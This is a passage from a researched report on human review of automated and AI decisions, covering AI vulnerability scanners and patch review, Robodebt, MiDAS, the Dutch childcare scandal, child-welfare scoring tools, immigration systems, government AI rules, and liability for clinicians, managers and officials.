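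Developers' success stories can omit the same information. Microsoft announced that an earlier version of its scanner had found 16 vulnerabilities in Windows but did not say how many candidates people had to check to find them, according to iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs*. Microsoft did report that the scanner found all 21 flaws planted in a test program without a false alarm. That is encouraging, but the curl results show how important it can be to judge whether a real bug is also a security risk.

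### Approving AI-written fixes

A fix can be more dangerous than a report because it changes the software. A few new lines might remove a vulnerability but break another program that depends on the old behaviour, so the reviewer has to understand the surrounding code as well as the change.

AI already writes many security fixes, but their quality varies. Help Net Security's *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (2026) cites Google's statement that its CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes between April and October 2025. Some patches Anthropic's scanner sent to curl were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to analyse the report and write the fix. Eleven of the reported bugs were still pending when Stenberg published his account.

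A second AI could review the patches, but it might make the same mistakes as the first. Ghanem expresses this mathematically. Let b be the probability that the first model writes a flawed patch for a given task, and t the probability that the second misses the flaw. Averaged over many tasks, the share of patches that are flawed and get through is

E[bt] = E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the second model tends to miss flaws on the same tasks where the first tends to create them. Suppose 5 per cent of the first model's patches are flawed, and the second model misses 10 per cent of flaws that testers have planted. If their mistakes were unrelated, 0.5 per cent of all patches would be flawed and pass the second model's review. But if the second model misses 40 per cent of the first model's flaws, the share is 2 per cent.

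Buying the second model from another company may not be enough, because companies train their models on much of the same public code. Ghanem cites an experiment in which five models voted on the answer, which produced less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the models' mistakes had been independent. Conventional software tests are more independent of the model, but they check only what someone thought to test.

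Human reviewers can also repeat the AI's mistakes if they anchor on its explanation. Curl's maintainers rejected the backwards report because they knew how the program was supposed to behave. A newcomer who started from the report's explanation could easily have approved the patch, and so could a second AI that took the explanation as true.

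## What happens when public officials review automated decisions about citizens?

A person who loses an unemployment benefit cannot apply to another agency, whereas a loan applicant refused by one lender can try another, and someone who distrusts curl's maintainers can install a different program. Public bodies can also often enforce their decisions without going to court first, as Michigan's unemployment agency did when it took money from people's wages and tax refunds.

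Many statutes also give officials discretion to choose between several lawful outcomes. For example, a benefits law might say that an agency "may" waive a debt if repaying it would cause hardship. In countries with English-style administrative law, officials must actually exercise this discretion, and a court can overturn a decision that merely followed a fixed rule. An official who never waives a debt because the software never recommends it could be acting unlawfully, even if the software works as intended.

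Officials, like lenders, usually have to give reasons for their decisions. A lender's reasons help an applicant decide what to do next, but an official's reasons must also let a tribunal check that the law allowed the decision, so it is not enough to say "the system gave you a high score".

Some public decisions involve no discretion. An official cannot grant a pension to someone who is a year too young, whatever their circumstances. A reviewer can still check whether the facts in such cases are right, and in Australia they were very often wrong.

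### Robodebt and the missing payslips

Australians on certain benefits had to report their income every fortnight, because it determined how much they received. The Department of Human Services looked for overpayments by comparing these reports with wage data from the tax office, as Information Age's *Crude and cruel* explains. In the scheme that became known as Robodebt, the department took a person's total pay and spread it evenly over the year.

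Suppose a student works full-time for six months, earns A$26,000, then studies for six months on a benefit with no other income, and reports all of this correctly. Averaging spreads the pay over 26 fortnights at A$1,000 per fortnight, so the student seems to have hidden A$13,000 during the 13 fortnights on the benefit. In an article for Austaxpolicy, the expert who examined the method for the later royal commission singles out students as a group for whom averaging was unlikely to be accurate, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

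Before Robodebt, an official who found a mismatch would typically have asked the employer for payroll records before claiming a debt. The scheme took officials out of the process, and the department asked the recipient to explain the mismatch instead. According to the published summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the department pursued supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people needed payslips from jobs they had left years before. If they could not find them or did not reply, the department could use the average.

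Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, or roughly A$4,000 each. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

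People reviewed some of these debts on appeal. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many decisions by the lower tier of the appeals tribunal rejected income averaging, yet the scheme continued. Tribunal members could cancel the debt in a particular case but could not stop the department from raising the next one the same way. The lower tier did not publish its decisions, and the department did not take them to the higher tier, which published its own. The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* reports that the commission's 57 recommendations included a body with the power to monitor automated decision-making.

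To catch Robodebt's errors, an official would have needed the payslips and permission to ignore the software's income average. An official told only to check the software's averaging would have approved nearly every debt, because the arithmetic was correct.

### MiDAS before and after human review

Like Robodebt, Michigan's MiDAS averaged people's earnings over weeks in which they may not have worked, but it also accused them of fraud. When an employer's records did not match a claim, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. It could treat a failure to reply within ten days as grounds for a fraud finding. The penalty could be four times the overpayment.

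The system started in October 2013 and cost $47 million, according to Boing Boing (2016). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud by mid-2015. The 93 per cent error rate given earlier comes from the state's review of some of these cases.

Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found only 8 per cent of fraud findings were upheld on appeal. People who appeal are probably more likely to be innocent than people who don't, so this figure alone would have been weak evidence about those who did not appeal. However, the later review did not depend on who had appealed, and it produced almost the same result.

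The auditor also found that the agency failed to notify people properly in 2014, which kept them from appealing in time.

Shortly before a critical audit came out, the agency began requiring staff to review fraud findings before issuing them. However, 44 per cent of the accusations handled by a person were also wrong. This is less than half the error rate for the computer alone, but an employee could easily have taken an unanswered questionnaire for a sign of guilt, as the software did.

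Bringing back human review also creates queues. Michigan Capitol Confidential, the news service of a free-market think tank, reports that the agency recorded 300,000 fraud referrals between January 2020 and December 2022 and closed 99.9 per cent of them after a manual review. But it also had about 800,000 open fraud investigations, and had made no payments in nearly 80 per cent of them. Many of these claims may have been fraudulent, since criminals targeted unemployment schemes during the pandemic, but people with honest unpaid claims had to wait for a review without money.

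### The files that Dutch officials received

Dutch parents on modest incomes could claim back much of the cost of childcare from the tax authority. To decide which claims to check, the authority used a "risk classification model", which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes as a system that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. An official then had to review the flagged claims by hand.

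In the Dutch childcare benefit case, unlike in Australia and Michigan, a person looked at the file. But Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) says that the official received no information about why the score was high. The model counted non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. An official who knew this could have objected, but one who saw only a high score could reasonably assume that something in the claim was suspicious.

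The model also adjusted itself over time, and Amnesty describes the result as a discriminatory loop. As a simplified example of how such a loop can start, suppose that 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch parents each make a claim, and 100 claims in each group contain a mistake. If officials check 20 per cent of the Dutch claims and 80 per cent of the others, they find about 20 mistakes among the Dutch parents and 80 among the non-Dutch. A model that learned from those totals would rate non-Dutch parents as four times as risky, although both groups made the same number of mistakes. All the officials' findings would be correct, so checking them for errors would not expose the problem.

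How officials treated a mistake mattered as much as how they found it. The authorities read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit over small faults, such as a missing payment or signature, and the highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* reports that tens of thousands of parents had to repay large sums, sometimes more than €100,000, and that the overwhelming majority of the victims had immigrant backgrounds.

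A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that officials, ministers, parliament and the courts had all failed these parents, and the government resigned the next month. The Dutch data protection authority separately found that using nationality in the risk model was unlawful and discriminatory. The model was only part of the scandal. Officials also investigated all the parents who used certain childcare agencies, and would have applied the harsh repayment rule to any family they checked.

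In May 2026, a commission in the Netherlands urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a person check before the decision? | Usually not | Often not, until the agency changed its process | Yes, if the model flagged the claim |
| Main fault | Averaged income treated as real income | Mismatches and silence treated as fraud | Nationality treated as a sign of risk |
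| People or cases affected | More than 400,000 people | 53,633 flagged cases | Tens of thousands of parents |
| What a useful reviewer would have needed | Payslips, and permission to ignore the average | Contact with the claimant, and evidence of intent | The reasons for the score, and some unflagged files to compare |

### Polish advisers who left the computer's answer alone

Scandals are a biased sample of how officials review automated decisions, because cases in which officials corrected the software rarely lead to an inquiry. Studies of how often officials depart from the software's recommendations give a more balanced picture.

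The Polish system mentioned earlier is at one extreme. Job centres used it from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. An adviser asked the questions and entered the answers on a computer. According to GISWatch, each entry received a score from 0 to 8, and the total determined the profile and what help the person could apply for. Niklas notes in *Profiling the unemployed* that the questions sounded open but had fixed answers. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22. About 2 per cent of people ended up in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III.

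Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in profile III, which reduced their chances of getting help, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Advisers could change the profile but reportedly did so in only about one case in 200.

AlgorithmWatch also cites an official evaluation in which 44 per cent of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Many advisers must therefore have left profiles in place without much faith in them, so their doing so does not show that the profiles were nearly always right. The heavy workloads and managers' restrictions mentioned earlier are probably a better explanation than automation bias, which would require advisers to trust the system.

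Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska argue in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling excluded many unemployed people from help and deprived them of a right of appeal. Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Court on narrower grounds, arguing that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data it used. The challenge succeeded and the government abandoned profiling, but no court had ruled on whether the profiles were accurate.

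### Workers who noticed wrong scores

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, behaved very differently. They take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to rate each family's risk from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home reaches 18, the screen shows "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who does not want to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

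For a time the tool showed child-protection workers some wrong scores, because a fault made certain database searches return zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that the workers should have seen and compared them with what the workers did. This was an unusual opportunity, because nobody would deliberately show these workers false scores for an experiment.

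Workers investigated 66 per cent of all cases shown as mandatory but only 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They declined to investigate the other 43 per cent of the mislabelled cases, even though this meant going to a supervisor. That figure only approximates the share of errors workers caught, because a family may need a visit for reasons that the score leaves out.

The hotline workers were better at spotting scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 per cent of the families whose score should have been higher for investigation, and about 30 per cent of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the rest, so the workers had evidently noticed real differences between the families.

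De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers still heard the call and could open the family's records, where the missing history was visible. These workers had also made the same decisions for years without a score. The tool did not explain its scores, and the researchers are unsure whether an explanation would have helped. It might have exposed the fault, or led workers to think they did not need to open the records.

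The study measures errors against the score that the model should have produced. It therefore shows that workers can compensate for missing data, which is easier than recognising a bad prediction about a family when the model has complete data. The results are still encouraging, particularly because they come from real calls.

### Did the workers make the tool fairer?

Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) examined what would have happened to Black and white families if the Allegheny tool had decided alone. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, they reran their earlier study with corrected data from the county. The rates below cover cases in which workers had a choice.

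| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (estimated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The workers therefore prevented most of the disparity that the tool alone would have produced. But the gap was already 7.8 points before the county introduced the tool, so the workers and the tool together left it almost unchanged.

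The estimate for the tool alone also depends on the threshold the researchers chose. They assumed that every child the tool rated as high risk would be investigated, which comes to 58 per cent of all the children. The workers investigated far fewer. A county with too few investigators for that many visits would have to set a higher threshold, which could produce a different gap. A gap in investigation rates does not by itself show which investigations were unnecessary.

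The corrected data also overturned the earlier finding that the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers using it. In the second analysis, the tool was 2 points less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better. They also point out that the tool predicts whether a child will enter foster care, while workers decide whether a visit is needed now.

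*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides stronger evidence on how such a tool affects children, because it reports a randomised trial. Teams of about five child-protection workers in another American county reviewed 4,681 reported families. For a random share of these families, the teams could look at a score from 1 to 20 before deciding whether to investigate. They looked at the score in at least 73 per cent of those decisions and were free to ignore it.

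Children whose cases came with a score later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that, with the score, they did not have to search through a family's history and could focus more on what had changed. They also investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, without a detectable increase in harm. However, only 4 per cent of the children were Black, and the reductions in inequality in hospital admissions were not statistically significant.

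The trial compared decisions made with and without the tool. Legal and practical constraints prevented it from letting the algorithm decide alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how the algorithm would have performed. They conclude that workers using the tool would probably have made more accurate and fairer decisions than the algorithm alone. This is plausible, but unlike the fall in injuries, it rests on modelling.

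### Advice that fits a stereotype

Discretion can also allow people to accept or reject advice based on prejudice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for this "selective adherence" in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some believed an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed a human expert had.

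In the first two experiments, members of the public did not follow the algorithm's advice more than the expert's, so the researchers found no sign of automation bias. In the second experiment, however, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

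The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants, and the pattern did not appear. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal and suggest that the officials had become more alert to discrimination. That may be right, but it is a guess made after seeing the result. The experiments show that the public can follow advice selectively, and that officials did not in one study carried out at an unusual time. They are sometimes described as showing that officials do so too, which goes beyond the findings.

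Selective adherence would be hard to detect from an overall override rate. Suppose a caseworker rejects 10 per cent of fraud warnings about citizens and 2 per cent of those about immigrants, although the warnings are wrong equally often for both groups. The overall rate could look acceptable, and each decision could seem defensible.

### Why the results differ

Workers in Allegheny County refused about a third of the "mandatory" investigations, nearly seventy times the rate at which Polish advisers changed profiles. Trust in the software cannot explain the difference, because many Polish job centres disliked theirs. The Allegheny workers had a caller's account of what was happening to the child. The Polish advisers' interviews had already gone into the score as fixed answers, and the process had no obvious place for anything that did not fit them.

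Allegheny workers and Polish advisers also faced different obstacles and consequences when they departed from the recommendation. Both groups needed some justification, but getting a supervisor's approval is routine in a child-welfare office, while some Polish managers forbade changes outright. An Allegheny worker who wrongly dismissed a call might later learn that a child had died, whereas a Polish adviser might never hear what became of someone who had been refused a training course.

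Most officials may fall somewhere between these cases. Snow interviewed frontline officials for *From satisficing to artificing* and found that they most often combined the tool with their own judgement, less often ignored it, and rarely just deferred to it. People tend to describe their own work as thoughtful, so interviews probably understate deference.

Frequent disagreement with software doesn't prove good judgement either. Green cites evidence that American judges regularly depart from algorithmic advice and usually make worse decisions when they do. The Allegheny studies and the randomised trial are persuasive because they checked what happened afterwards, in visits to families and in hospital records.

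### Immigration tools in Britain

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a system called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend people for enforcement action, and officials make the decisions. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint by a campaign group, says the recommendations concern actions such as detaining and removing people and denying them access to services.

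The complaint also covers a tool for people on immigration bail who wear GPS ankle tags. Every three months, officials review whether each person still needs the tag. The tool calculates a "harm score", which sets the minimum time before the person can swap the tag for a handheld tracker that requires fingerprints several times a day. It then recommends whether to make the swap. The Home Office says it carried out 1,768 of these reviews in 12 weeks in 2023, when it was using the tool in every case.

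Privacy International alleges that unclear guidance and the design of both tools encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. It also alleges that some of the resulting decisions may be solely automated and breach Article 22. According to press reports from 2024, officials had to explain why they rejected an IPIC recommendation, but not why they accepted one. If so, the design resembles that of the emissions experiment described earlier, in which people who had to do more work to disagree did so less often.

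These are a campaign group's allegations, not findings by a regulator or court, and its reading of the guidance does not show how officials behave. The Home Office has made this hard to check. Privacy International received information about how IPIC works only after a year of requests and a complaint to the ICO. The ICO later ruled that the Home Office could withhold the remaining details because releasing them might harm immigration control. That ruling was about freedom of information and did not consider whether IPIC is lawful.

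In March 2024 the ICO found that a Home Office pilot of GPS tagging broke data protection law because the department had not properly assessed how far tracking intruded on people's privacy. The decision did not assess the review tool.

Home Office staff have also tested AI on asylum cases. One tool summarises interview transcripts, and another answers questions about policy on the applicant's country. According to Electronic Immigration Network, the first saved 23 minutes per case and the second saved 37, and the Home Office found no apparent effect on the quality of decisions. However, the summaries were sometimes inaccurate and did not show where in the transcript a statement came from. A caseworker checking a statement would have to search the transcript for it, which would use up some of the time saved. By contrast, the court reviewers described earlier, who became faster and more accurate,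 had an assistant that cited the documents.

The people who have to notice these inaccuracies are often new to the job. Inspectors found that asylum decision-makers who left had typically stayed only about 11 months, according to a later summary by the Electronic Immigration Network. Experience of deciding cases without software helped the Allegheny workers, but few of these decision-makers can have had it.

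Mistakes can also be hard to correct afterwards. *An inspection of administrative reviews*, by the official immigration inspectorate (ICIBI), explains that a 2014 law removed the right to appeal to a tribunal against various immigration decisions. People affected can instead ask the Home Office for an internal review. The inspectors found that long delays and too few staff made these reviews less effective at correcting errors. Unlike a judge, a second official from the same department may also share the first one's assumptions.

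### Canada's impact levels

Before an automated system goes into use, Canada's federal government decides how much human involvement it needs. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers software that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them. A department must first complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system, its data and the people it affects. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels.

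| Level | Likely effect on people | Can the system decide alone? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | Yes |
| II | Moderate, usually short-term and reversible | Yes |
| III | High, hard to reverse | No, a person must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high, irreversible | No, a person must make the final decision |

Each level covers a quarter of the possible score. A department that has taken at least 80 per cent of the listed precautions can deduct 15 per cent from its score. A system that scores 55 per cent would then drop below 50, from level III to level II, and would no longer need a person to make the final decision. Some of the precautions may well make the system safer, but a department can in effect remove the requirement for human review through its own answers to the questionnaire.

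The emphasis on reversibility also has a weakness, because cancelling a decision doesn't always undo its effects. Robodebt's designers might have called its effects reversible because an agency can easily cancel a wrongful benefit debt, but cancelling the debt would not return a car that someone had already sold to pay it.

Besides a final signature, the directive requires departments to test for bias, explain decisions to the people affected, tell them how to challenge a decision and publish their assessments. In the Dutch case, a duty to explain would have helped more than the human check, because officials would have had to find out why the authority had picked a parent's claim before they could tell her. Publishing the assessments also matters, since researchers used one to discover that Canadian visa officers do not know the rules that sort their cases.

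### American rules for high-impact AI

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for AI in US federal agencies. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety, such as whether someone can access an essential public service. Agencies had a year to bring high-impact systems up to minimum requirements or stop using them.

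They must test high-impact AI before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train its operators. They must also ensure suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or specify how long a review should take.

M-25-21 avoids the incentive that Article 22 creates to exaggerate what reviewers do. AI can be high-impact under M-25-21 whether or not a person oversees the decision, so adding a reviewer does not excuse an agency from testing the system. An agency might still argue that a score is not the "principal basis" for a decision because its officials treat it as only one factor among several.

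The memorandum replaced 2024 rules that let people, where practicable, opt out of AI and have a person handle their case. It keeps the right to contest a decision afterwards, but the person affected has to do so and may not find out in time, as in Michigan. Each agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement, for instance if it would seriously obstruct the agency's work.

The rules bind federal agencies, but states run many of the programmes in which Americans are most likely to encounter this kind of software, including unemployment insurance and child protection. The rules would not cover MiDAS or the Allegheny tool.

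## Who answers when the reviewer approves a wrong output?

Suppose an AI drafts a report that a scan is clear, a radiologist approves it, and the patient turns out to have a tumour. The patient is owed an explanation and may sue for compensation. The medical regulator may investigate whether the radiologist is fit to practise, and can restrict their licence even if nobody sues. The hospital must satisfy its own regulators that it runs a safe service.

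These duties often fall on different people. The hospital may pay compensation while the radiologist faces the regulator, and neither may be able to explain why the software missed the tumour. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of research on hospital AI, warns that people often confuse legal liability with the clinician's duties, the hospital's governance and the supplier's obligations, and that all of these remain poorly defined.

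### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly protect the system's reputation by absorbing the blame for its failure, even if they had little control over it.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. That tank was full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Press reports blamed human error, although the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with clogged filters. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to treating their actions as the whole explanation.

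She also mentions the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was plainly at fault. Uber had also given her the job of watching a road for hours in case she had to take over, which people do badly.

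Elish relies on a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so her article shows how blame can fall on an operator but not how often it does. Human-in-the-loop review makes it especially easy to find someone to blame, because the reviewer's name is already on the approval record.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., BMJ, 2026) argues that clinician review moves responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors. In its hypothetical example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid and sees a cyst that looks harmless, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If the doctor accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they must document and justify the decision, and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right.

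The arrangement depends on busy doctors caring for patients while also reliably catching the errors of systems whose workings they cannot see. Toro-Tobon doubts they can do both, and the experiments described earlier support those doubts, particularly the one in which family doctors failed to correct two-thirds of the flawed drafts. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that AI can reduce the clinician to a "sense check" who remains legally accountable for the result.

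In the article *Clinician in the AI Loop*, the consultancy Hardian Health accuses manufacturers of using clinicians to move risk out of their products. Developers can benefit from this even if nothing goes wrong. In the United States, for example, some software avoids medical device regulation partly because a doctor can check its advice.

### Why keep a named decision-maker?

Relieving the doctor of responsibility would not automatically make the developer responsible. Software cannot owe anyone a duty of care, and its developer may be a foreign company that has never dealt with the patient. If a named doctor is responsible, the patient can bring a claim against someone whose conduct courts already know how to judge. The patients suing Cigna, for instance, can point to a promise that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary.

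In the focus groups for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, patients insisted that a physician must take responsibility for the decision. The physicians agreed that they were responsible, but complained that they had no control over how the tools worked. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38 per cent of the junior doctors thought the clinician alone should be responsible for a mistake involving AI. Another 38 per cent thought the developer should share the responsibility, but nobody thought the developer alone should be responsible.

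These opinions show who people expect to answer for the error, but that person may not be the one best able to prevent the harm. Price (2026) argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that giving physicians final responsibility poorly reflects modern medicine, because research shows they are badly prepared for it.

The law can keep the doctor's duty in place and add duties for others, which is roughly the view Berz (2026) takes in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. The clinician would remain the legally accountable decision-maker, but those who design, approve and endorse an AI system would have to do more to justify relying on it.

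However, naming a reviewer does not guarantee that an injured patient will be compensated. A reviewer is negligent only if they acted unreasonably. If an error was so subtle that most competent doctors would have missed it, the doctor who approved the output was probably not negligent, and the patient would need a claim against the hospital or developer instead.

### Medicine: following the AI or overriding it

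In England, under the test from the 1957 case *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did as proper. The House of Lords added in *Bolitho* in 1997 that a court can reject that opinion if it has no logical basis. A doctor who approved a wrong AI output would therefore need to show that responsible colleagues might have relied on it in the same way.

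Berz argues that a doctor should not have to follow an AI merely because it is more accurate on average. She thinks this duty arises only if the hospital has endorsed the tool and the doctor has enough information to judge it, both before using it and when interpreting a particular output. She adds that courts may draw conclusions against a party that fails to keep or disclose information it controls. This gives hospitals a reason to save the AI's original output as well as the report the doctor signed.

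Patients in England normally sue the NHS trust rather than the doctor it employs, so the doctor rarely pays personally. In the United States, patients more often sue the doctor directly. The doctor usually has insurance, and a jury may decide whether the doctor was negligent.

Researchers have asked people to judge invented cases because there have been too few real ones to study. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants read about radiologists who had missed an abnormality. The table shows the results for a missed brain bleed. The no-AI figure comes from AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, and the other figures come from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a page by AZmed, which sells radiology software.

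| What the mock jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56.3% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50.0% |
| The AI found the bleed, but the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% |
| The same, and half of the AI's warnings are false | 48.8% |

A radiologist who agreed with a wrong all-clear therefore fared slightly better with jurors than one who had worked alone, while one who overrode a correct warning fared much worse. Telling jurors how often the AI raised false alarms removed the penalty for overriding it. But the radiologist had missed a real abnormality in every version, so the experiment tests only half of the thyroid doctor's dilemma and does not show how jurors would treat a doctor who accepted a false alarm and ordered a harmful biopsy.

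A later experiment with 282 participants used the same brain bleed. When the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's warning, and wrongly rejected the warning, 74.7 per cent of mock jurors sided with the patient. When the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the warning, and reached the same wrong conclusion, 52.9 per cent did. The second reading reduced the blame but did not help the patient. The radiologist disagreed with the AI in both versions, so AuntMinnie's description of the difference as a penalty for rubber-stamping does not fit.

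*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgments of the American public, the German public and German doctors. The study included doctors because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts. Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed after her doctor followed or overrode an AI's advice on her chemotherapy dose. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

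| The doctor's decision | American public | German doctors | German public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to give the standard dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Overrode advice to give the standard dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Followed advice to give a non-standard dose | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Overrode advice to give a non-standard dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The article prints the German doctors' third rating as 60.07, an evident misprint.)

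Participants rated following and overriding unusual AI advice about equally. This suggests that malpractice law would not discourage doctors from following such advice, contrary to what legal scholars had feared. When the AI recommended standard care, all three groups rated overriding it as clearly worse than following it. A doctor concerned only about being sued would therefore have little reason to override such advice, even if the standard dose seemed wrong for the patient.

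The study covers only one scenario, and the researchers collected the answers in 2023 and 2024. All the averages are above the midpoint of the scale, so participants generally found even the least popular decision defensible.

Patients may also blame the hospital. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), participants held hospitals more responsible for harm involving AI than for harm involving only a human physician, and said they would be more likely to complain or take legal action. The reaction was weaker if the physician had worked interactively with the AI. Hospitals therefore have a reason to keep a doctor visibly involved, even if the doctor catches few errors.

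### Finance: the manager who allowed it

A bank's customers deal with the bank, so the bank generally cannot avoid responsibility by blaming an analyst or a software supplier. In Britain, a customer can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the bank to pay compensation.

Britain also makes individual executives answerable to regulators. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, senior managers have written statements of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can act against the manager, but they have to prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

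In 2018, many customers of TSB, a British bank, lost access to their accounts when it moved them to a new computer system. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer £81,620, partly because he had not done enough to check that the supplier was ready. A manager who accepted a supplier's word that its AI credit model was accurate, or that analysts would catch its mistakes, could face similar scrutiny.

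This reverses the moral crumple zone by moving responsibility up to the person who can set analysts' workloads and order tests. Analysts still have to follow rules on care and honest conduct, but a regulator that finds rubber-stamping can ask who designed the job. The regime does not itself compensate customers, and regulators have rarely fined senior managers.

### Cybersecurity: the board and the analyst

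EU law also makes an organisation's management responsible for cybersecurity. The NIS 2 Directive covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. Article 20 requires their management bodies to approve cybersecurity measures, oversee how staff carry them out and take training. EU countries must make it possible to hold these managers liable for infringements, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the form of liability depends on national law. Sanctions can include a temporary ban from management, according to *NIS 2 Management Liability*, a guide by the security company Bastion.

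NIS2 requires appropriate precautions, so a missed alert does not by itself break it. If an AI closes a genuine alert and an analyst approves the closure, the regulator would probably ask whether the board had approved a sensible process. A board that let analysts close hundreds of alerts an hour, and never tested whether they noticed mistakes, would struggle to show that it had.

Security analysts generally do not need a licence, so no professional body can strike them off. In England, they could also defend a negligence claim under *Bolam*, which covers other skilled work as well as medicine. But an analyst who misses an attack probably has more to fear from their employer than from a lawsuit, and *Bolam* does not govern dismissals. The employer decides what went wrong, even if its own staffing contributed to the mistake.

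Hackers stole data about some 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Its former chief executive told Congress that an employee had failed to pass on an instruction to fix a known flaw, and that a scan had failed to detect the flaw. The employee may well have made a mistake, but Equifax's managers were responsible for a process in which one missed message could matter so much.

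### Government: a cancelled decision and a bill for taxpayers

When a public official approves a wrong output, the courts usually judge the decision rather than the official. In judicial review, a court decides whether the agency acted lawfully. If it did not, the court can cancel the decision and tell the agency to decide again. The court can also find that the agency's method was unlawful, which may help thousands of people who never sued, whereas a negligence case normally concerns the harm to one claimant.

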